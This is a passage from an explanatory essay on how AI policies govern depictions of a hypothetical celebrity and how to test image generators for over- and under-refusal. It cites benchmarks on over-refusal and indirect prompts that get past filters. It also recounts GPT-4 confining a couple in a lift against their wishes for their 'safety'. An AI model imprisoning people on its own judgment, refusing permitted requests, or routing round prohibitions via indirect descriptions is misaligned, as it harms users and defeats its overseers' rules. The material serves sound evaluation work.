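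OpenAI still uses rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, which is least useful in cases the writer did not fully anticipate. The passage also warns against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, because the model then replaces that person's judgment with its own.

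Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that thoroughly explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons behind them, and Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Giving a reason would help with Pell. If the model is told that the company wants to stop advertisers from profiting from her fame without her consent, it can infer that her broadcaster's poster is harmless once it has evidence that she agreed to it. It can also infer that the slogan may be a problem, although no draft mentions slogans.

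The drawback, as usual with broad standards, is that customers can't tell in advance what the model will refuse. A model may also follow the purpose of an instruction much further than its author intended. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4 to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 played a lift operator in a city locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked for the lobby, it shut them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them in might do more harm than good.

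Newer models may interpret vague instructions more sensibly and agree more often than GPT-4 and the five models that judged Anthropic's rules, all of which are now old. But better judgment will not remove every disagreement. Goodwin and Alarcon were both experienced judges who understood the facts of White's case, and they still disagreed about the robot because they valued different things. If the company doesn't say which of them it agrees with, even an excellent model has to choose for it.

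Examples can convey such a choice if they include hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. A developer who illustrated the rule about Pell with only the portrait and the news report would make the same mistake, because the robot is the case that needs explaining.

Mowshowitz also reports a new note that OpenAI's model should not use delegation or indirect action to get round a prohibition. A language model that may not depict Pell arguably breaks that principle if it sends an image generator a detailed description of her without her name. In 2023, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to do much the same with artists, though in that case the company itself had authorised the indirect approach.

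### What published specifications say about creators and likeness

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the specification in May 2024, lists "Respect creators and their rights" among its rules. In the October 2025 version, the instruction in the section of that name was a single sentence requiring the model to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users could override it.

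The two examples accompanying that sentence both concern copying or obtaining a finished work. In one, the model declines to provide a song's full lyrics but offers to analyse its themes, and in the other, it declines to bypass a newspaper's paywall. They give little help with the robot, which copies no text and might not even resemble Pell's face. It isn't obvious that a quiz-show host counts as a creator, or that her right to control the use of her identity counts as intellectual property. The sentence also doesn't specify an audience or how strongly an output must suggest a person. OpenAI mentions likeness more directly in a comment on erotica, where it promises a hard line against sexual deepfakes, but that would not cover the robot, which is clothed and selling phones.

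A developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models can fill some of these gaps with its own rule. Under the same 2025 document, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and a request can conflict with a rule's implied intent as well as its wording. If the phone advertiser asked for a host in a green gown standing before nine doors, a model that followed the document would have grounds to refuse even under the name list, provided it inferred that the list was meant to protect more than the name.

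OpenAI has been more specific about particular products. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reported that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would never produce images of recognisable public figures without their permission, while owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out. The policy on public figures clearly covers a realistic portrait of Pell, and probably the caricature too, even though the company in the example wants to allow it. It is less clear whether the policy covers the robot, which viewers recognise as a reference to Pell but don't mistake for a picture of her.

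Even a precise specification describes only how the developer wants a model to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Reading the spec therefore wouldn't tell Pell's lawyers whether ChatGPT would draw the robot.

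## Testing where a model draws the line

Pell's lawyers would learn little from asking ChatGPT for the robot once. Another customer's wording might get a different answer, and a model that refused to draw the robot might also refuse to draw any woman in a green dress. A better test is to make a series of requests, from harmless to clearly forbidden, and compare the model's refusals with what people think of when they see the pictures.

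### Adding one cue at a time

Suppose a researcher starts with a picture that nobody would connect with Pell, an advertisement in which a robot holds up a phone. She makes eight more versions, each with one more cue, and shows each version to a different group of 100 adults who watch television quizzes. She asks them whom, if anyone, it brings to mind. Nobody sees two versions, because a person who has recognised Pell in a fuller picture will look for her in the others. The researcher then asks two image generators, A and B, for each version 100 times in varied wording and counts the refusals. These are invented results:

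| Number of cues | Cue added | Viewers who name Pell | A refuses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Microphone | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | Long gown | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| 3 | Green cloth | 13% | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | Sequins | 26% | 88% | 5% |
| 5 | Nine doors | 51% | 98% | 12% |
| 6 | Numbers on the doors | 75% | 100% | 27% |
| 7 | "Mind the draught" on a sign | 87% | 100% | 50% |
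| 8 | Pell's hairstyle | 95% | 100% | 73% |

The viewers' answers follow an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k − k₀)/s))

P is the share of viewers who name Pell, k is the number of cues, and exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The curve reaches 50 per cent at k₀, and s sets the width of the range of cue counts over which viewers disagree. The researcher picks the values that best fit her results, here k₀ = 5 and s = 1. For six cues, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73 per cent, close to the 75 per cent she measured. If s were 2, it would take four additional cues instead of two to raise recognition from 27 to 73 per cent.

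The same formula fits the refusals, with k₀ = 3 and s = 0.5 for A, and k₀ = 7 and s = 1 for B. Under the company's rule, a model should refuse an advertisement if at least half of quiz viewers would name Pell, so refusals should begin at five cues. A refuses too early, rejecting 88 per cent of requests with four cues, although only 26 per cent of viewers would think of Pell. The picture with six cues is the robot that the company wants to block, but B accepts 73 per cent of requests for it, so it refuses too late.

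A different rule would move the target. For a threshold T, the curve gives the matching number of cues:

k = k₀ + s × ln(T/(1 − T))

If the company forbade anything that a quarter of viewers would recognise, the threshold would be 5 + ln(1/3), or about 3.9 cues. Refusals should then begin at four cues, so A's refusals at four would be correct.

A good model's refusal curve should be steeper than the viewers' curve. The viewers' band is wide because some people know Pell better than others, but a wide band in the refusals means the model treats similar requests differently from one try to the next. With a threshold of half, an ideal model would never refuse at four cues and always refuse at five.

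Counting refusals is not enough, because a model can accept a request and then draw something harmless, such as a robot in a blue coat. Hoag and colleagues therefore recorded three outcomes: a refusal, a picture with a recognisable subject, and a picture without one. For Pell, the researcher should show the pictures B produces to new groups of viewers before counting them as misses.

### Cues of unequal weight

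Counting cues treats a microphone and a hairstyle as equal, which can make the predictions badly wrong. The curve correctly predicts the 12 per cent recognition that the company measured earlier for the unnamed woman in the clothes catalogue, who has three cues: a long gown, green cloth and sequins. The empty game board on the school poster has only two, the doors and their numbers, so the curve predicts 5 per cent, but the company found that 35 per cent of viewers thought of Pell. A realistic portrait of Pell in a plain jacket might have just one cue, her face, and nearly everyone would recognise it.

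The order of the series also affects k₀. The doors and numbers came late, when the gown had already reminded some viewers of Pell. If the researcher had started with them, the curve would have risen much sooner and k₀ would have been lower, even with the same Pell and the same viewers.

A better design shows people random combinations of cues and estimates a weight for each:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)))

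Each c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if absent, each w is the cue's weight, and b reflects how often people name Pell when there are no cues. Each weight is the logarithm of a ratio like those that readers of Samsung's advertisement could multiply to identify Vanna White. With b = −5, the doors and numbers need a combined weight of about 4.4 to produce the 35 per cent. Pairs of cues that overlap or strengthen each other need an extra term. Eight cues have 256 possible combinations, so the researcher would probably test a sample.

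Removing single cues from a picture takes fewer resources and can show whether a model responds to the same things as people. Judge Kozinski imagined removing the *Wheel of Fortune* board. Suppose that taking the numbers off the doors reduces recognition of the robot from 75 to 51 per cent but leaves a model's refusals at 90 per cent. If leaving out the word "sequinned" reduces recognition only to 70 per cent but refusals to 5 per cent, the model is apparently reacting to a word that has little effect on whether viewers recognise the robot.

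Older research on vision suggests choosing the starting pictures carefully. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs to the smallest piece that people could still recognise, then cropped them slightly further. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), that second crop reduced the share of people who recognised the object by 0.71 on average, while recognition by computer vision programs fell by 0.14. But Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found that sudden failures were much more prominent in neural networks than in people. Some networks recognised one crop but not another that differed by a single row of pixels.

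How researchers selected the images may explain much of this conflict. Ullman's team started with images at the limit of human recognition, and a program's limit may be different. Pell's researcher should therefore remove cues both from pictures that about half of viewers recognise and from pictures that the model refuses about half the time.

### Matched pairs and neighbouring concepts

A matched pair is two requests that differ, as far as possible, only in one feature that should change the answer. Both requests in one pair could ask for the robot at the game board, the first for a phone advertisement and the second for a magazine article mocking Pell. In another pair, both could ask for a phone advertisement with the green gown, but the second would replace the doors with a plain curtain. The researcher should give credit only when the model gets both requests right, because a model that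 refuses everything gets half of the individual requests right but none of the pairs.

In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues called groups of such examples contrast sets. They made small changes to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer, and checked whether a model's answer changed too. Paul Röttger and colleagues applied a similar idea to refusals in XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten prompts. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse this harmless question.

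Newer pairs keep the sensitive subject and change what the user wants done with it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request for a factual explanation of a named event or institution with a request to argue for a position on it. A model can't tell these apart by looking for a forbidden topic. Training on such pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests near the boundary, while refusals of requests the model should reject stayed high.

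The test should also include neighbouring concepts, like the unrelated characters, companions and lookalikes that *InGuard* is meant to allow. For Pell, these might be another quiz host, a contestant on *Nine Doors*, and a singer in a green sequinned gown. The singer is the most useful case, because a model can pass the other two just by identifying them.

A test needs several wordings of each request, because a language model may refuse one and accept a close equivalent. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for such cases in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using 2,000 harmless requests that sounded risky and five paraphrases of each. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7 per cent of the prompts, but 41 per cent of Mistral's refusals were far out of line with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent of Qwen's.

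An overall refusal rate can therefore hide large inconsistencies in what a model refuses. But the researchers' score is hard to interpret because it combines differences in wording with differences in how the model processed the words. Pell thinks it would be simpler to count how often a model accepts one description of a picture and refuses another description of the same picture, such as "green sequinned gown" and "glittering emerald dress".

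### Several audiences and languages

The curve for quiz viewers doesn't apply to everyone. Suppose that k₀ is 3.5 for regular viewers of *Nine Doors* and 7 for the general public, with s = 1 for both. In the picture with five cues, 82 per cent of regular viewers would recognise Pell, but only 12 per cent of the public would. Refusing to produce the picture would be right if the rule were based on recognition by regular viewers, but would be overblocking if it were based on recognition by the public. Averaging the two rates would give 47 per cent, which isn't accurate for either group.

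Language can change both curves. "Mind the draught" means nothing to a German viewer who has never seen the programme, and a model might refuse a description in English but accept it in German. The researcher needs to translate the requests and have speakers of each language judge the pictures. *Who Pays More for Safety?* tested harmless prompts in English and five other languages, with 100 prompts per language from each of three collections. It found a noticeable number of refusals in every language and with every model, so a company that checks for overblocking only in English could miss much of it.

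### Benchmarks for indirect prompts

In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced ImplicitBench, a collection of more than 2,000 indirect prompts. Over 200 describe symbols such as landmarks, foods and logos, about 300 describe celebrities, and the rest could lead to violent, sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. The researchers gave the prompts to six image generators and made four pictures per prompt. They used GPT-4V and human checks to judge the symbols, and a face-recognition program to compare each celebrity picture with five real photographs.

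The generators drew the intended symbol 82 to 89 per cent of the time. Landmarks, food and clothing usually appeared, but logos did so only 36 to 61 per cent of the time. Famous people appeared more often than obscure ones. The two DALL-E models sometimes invented a person who fitted part of the description, which may be what a developer wants. Some prompts were barely indirect, such as the one for Michael Jackson, which called him the "King of Pop", a nickname that a good blocklist would include.

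Hoag and colleagues' 2026 benchmark is more systematic. Each subject has nine prompts: one with only the name and some basic information, two that add a description to the name, two short descriptions, two long ones and two lists of keywords. Adding a description to the name didn't help users get past the filters. The generators drew well-known subjects 1.7 times as often as less popular ones but refused them only 1.2 times as often. Results were similar for Western and Eastern subjects.

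The researchers also published the results of 56 requests for each of three subjects, using fourteen generators and four kinds of prompt:

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable, according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 |
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 |

Craig's row shows why refusals alone are a poor measure. The generators refused few requests for him but usually failed to draw him recognisably.

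This benchmark can't measure overblocking because every request in it targets a restricted subject. The researchers also warn that they may have triggered extra refusals by adding details such as a character's series and by having a language model write the descriptions.

### Measuring refusals of permitted pictures

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested the opposite error. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless requests for pictures that might sound dangerous or illegal, and 1,785 genuinely harmful ones. The harmless prompts covered nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright. In the copyright category, "harmless" included fair and educational uses of protected work. These are the refusal rates there:

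| Image generator | Permitted requests refused | Prohibited requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3% | 11.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through OpenAI's interface for developers | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 47% | 72% |

Across all categories, generators that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 means identical rankings. For copyright, however, DALL·E 3's developer interface refused more than twice as many prohibited requests as Imagen 3 and fewer permitted ones. DALL·E 3 also behaved very differently through ChatGPT, so testing one product may reveal little about another that uses the same model.

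The percentages probably overstate how much overblocking an ordinary user would encounter, because Cheng and colleagues kept only harmless prompts that another model, Chameleon, had often refused. Some of the refusals may also have been right. On the permitted copyright requests, three AI judges found prohibited content in 16.5 to 24.5 per cent of results from each system except ChatGPT. Either some permitted requests led to forbidden pictures, or the judges were too strict.

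The correct answers on a test also depend on the policy. Cheng and colleagues show how a provider that allows only works by dead authors could generate new test prompts about *Hamlet* and Van Gogh. For Pell, the company would have to decide whether her broadcaster may use her likeness before it could count refusing the broadcaster's poster as an error.

### Looking for conflicts in the rules

Requests near the boundary test a model, but they can also test the policy if they set two parts of it against each other. For example, a comedian who wants a poster of the robot for a show mocking Pell is making satire and also selling tickets. The last draft of the company's rule allows satire unless it advertises a product, but leaves unclear whether a comedy show counts as a product.

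Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated such conflicts from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One request was for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its computing costs. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values.

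Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against it) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores for each value, and used the larger of the two. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 1 and the other six score 4. More than 70,000 of over 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

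The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using a majority vote of three AI judges. All five answers failed in 1.1 per cent of random scenarios and in 5.1 per cent of the scenarios where the models differed most. If five quite different answers all break the spec's rules, the spec may leave no good answer. In one case, giving the requested information seemed to break a safety rule, while refusing seemed to break the instruction to assume good intentions.

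The judges also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge objected to the omission, while another accepted the course because everything in it was true. Some of the failures the researchers counted may therefore be the judges' mistakes.

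Disagreement between models also can't reveal a fault they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers thought the spec required the models to write it. If every model refused the comedian's poster, a search for disagreement would miss it.

### Can a model replace the audience?

Surveying people about every picture is slow and costly, so a developer might ask a language model whom the robot would bring to mind. The American judge Kevin Newsom did something similar when he used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that another judge, Joshua Deahl, used it to test claims about common knowledge in a case about a dog left in a hot car. Deahl's question is closer to the one about Pell, because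 whether a picture evokes someone depends more on what people know than on what words mean.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with more than 1,300 people on 138 insurance disputes. The researchers asked each model about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was "not covered". Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict all nine times. Three models each answered all 138 disputes the same way under the simplest wording.

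GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the best wording, and a cut-off chosen using the human results, it would predict the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one case, a cracked bathtub leaked paint. Only 17 per cent of people thought the customer's insurance against escaping water covered the damage, but GPT-4's answers strongly favoured cover.

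All these models are now old, and most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Some of the questions contained double negatives that would confuse people too. Newer models may well do better, but greater accuracy would not remove a risk that Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) identify in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*. If tiny changes in wording can produce opposite answers, a judge may, even unintentionally, choose the wording that produces the preferred answer. The paper advises judges to use chatbots to find arguments they might have overlooked, rather than to ask directly what a term means.

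Market researchers have had some success with simulated consumers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Models gave unrealistic ratings when asked for a number, so the researchers had them answer in words and converted the answers into ratings by comparing them with standard statements.

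Models are worse at predicting how people will answer less familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The company behind the report sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Still, hardly anyone has asked whom a robot in a green gown brings to mind, so that question is much less familiar than Trump's approval, which pollsters have asked about thousands of times.

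A model can also get the average right and the spread wrong. Pew Research Center says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, which for Pell would make s too small. If a simulated audience had the right k₀ of 5 but an s of 0.4 instead of 1, it would predict 8 per cent recognition at four cues instead of 27. With a threshold of half, this error makes no difference, but with a threshold of a quarter, the company would allow a picture it ought to block.

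Vision models may also recognise a character where people would not. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 200 pictures each for Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario, including lookalikes. People familiar with the characters labelled the difficult pictures. The models caught nearly all the real matches but also accepted many lookalikes. When Claude 3.5 identified a picture as Spider-Man without seeing examples first, it was right only 42 per cent of the time.

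That figure is worse than it sounds, because a judge that answered yes to every picture would be right 41 per cent of the time. This follows from the ratio of 0.41 that the paper gives for Spider-Man, which is apparently the share of pictures that really showed him. Claude 3.5's figure and the always-yes figure are both 51 per cent for Batman and both 64 per cent for Mario. Claude 3.5 was apparently accepting almost everything, so its perfect record of catching real matches is little evidence that it could tell them from false ones.

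A developer can still use models to decide what to ask people. Brattle's *Synthetic Surveys as Early Stage Analytical Tools for Survey Work in Litigation* (2026), a consultancy's guide, recommends simulated surveys for exploring designs, but not as evidence. A model could rank 200 possible cues for Pell, and the researcher could test the 20 most promising on human viewers. She would need to check that the respondents were people, because Pew warns that someone could use AI accounts to fill in online surveys for money.

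### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the company improves its filter, tries 300 forbidden requests, and gets no recognisable picture of Pell. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it is p, and each trial is an independent draw from the same kinds of request, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time is:

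p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so the company would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, a service that received 100,000 such requests would produce about 1,000 forbidden pictures.

If the 300 trials are 30 trivial rewordings of each of 10 descriptions, the company may have learned about only 10 independent cases, and the upper limit for 10 clean trials is 26 per cent. If the judge overlooks a fifth of the recognisable pictures, the limit for 300 independent trials rises from 1 to about 1.25 per cent.

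The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. If the company tested requests about gowns and doors, it has learned almost nothing about catchphrases. It has also learned little about how often a determined user would succeed, because that user can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. A user who learns from each refusal could do better.

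The company needs a separate sample of permitted requests to measure overblocking. It also needs to repeat both tests when it changes the model or the filter. Hoag and colleagues warn that the systems they tested may have changed since.
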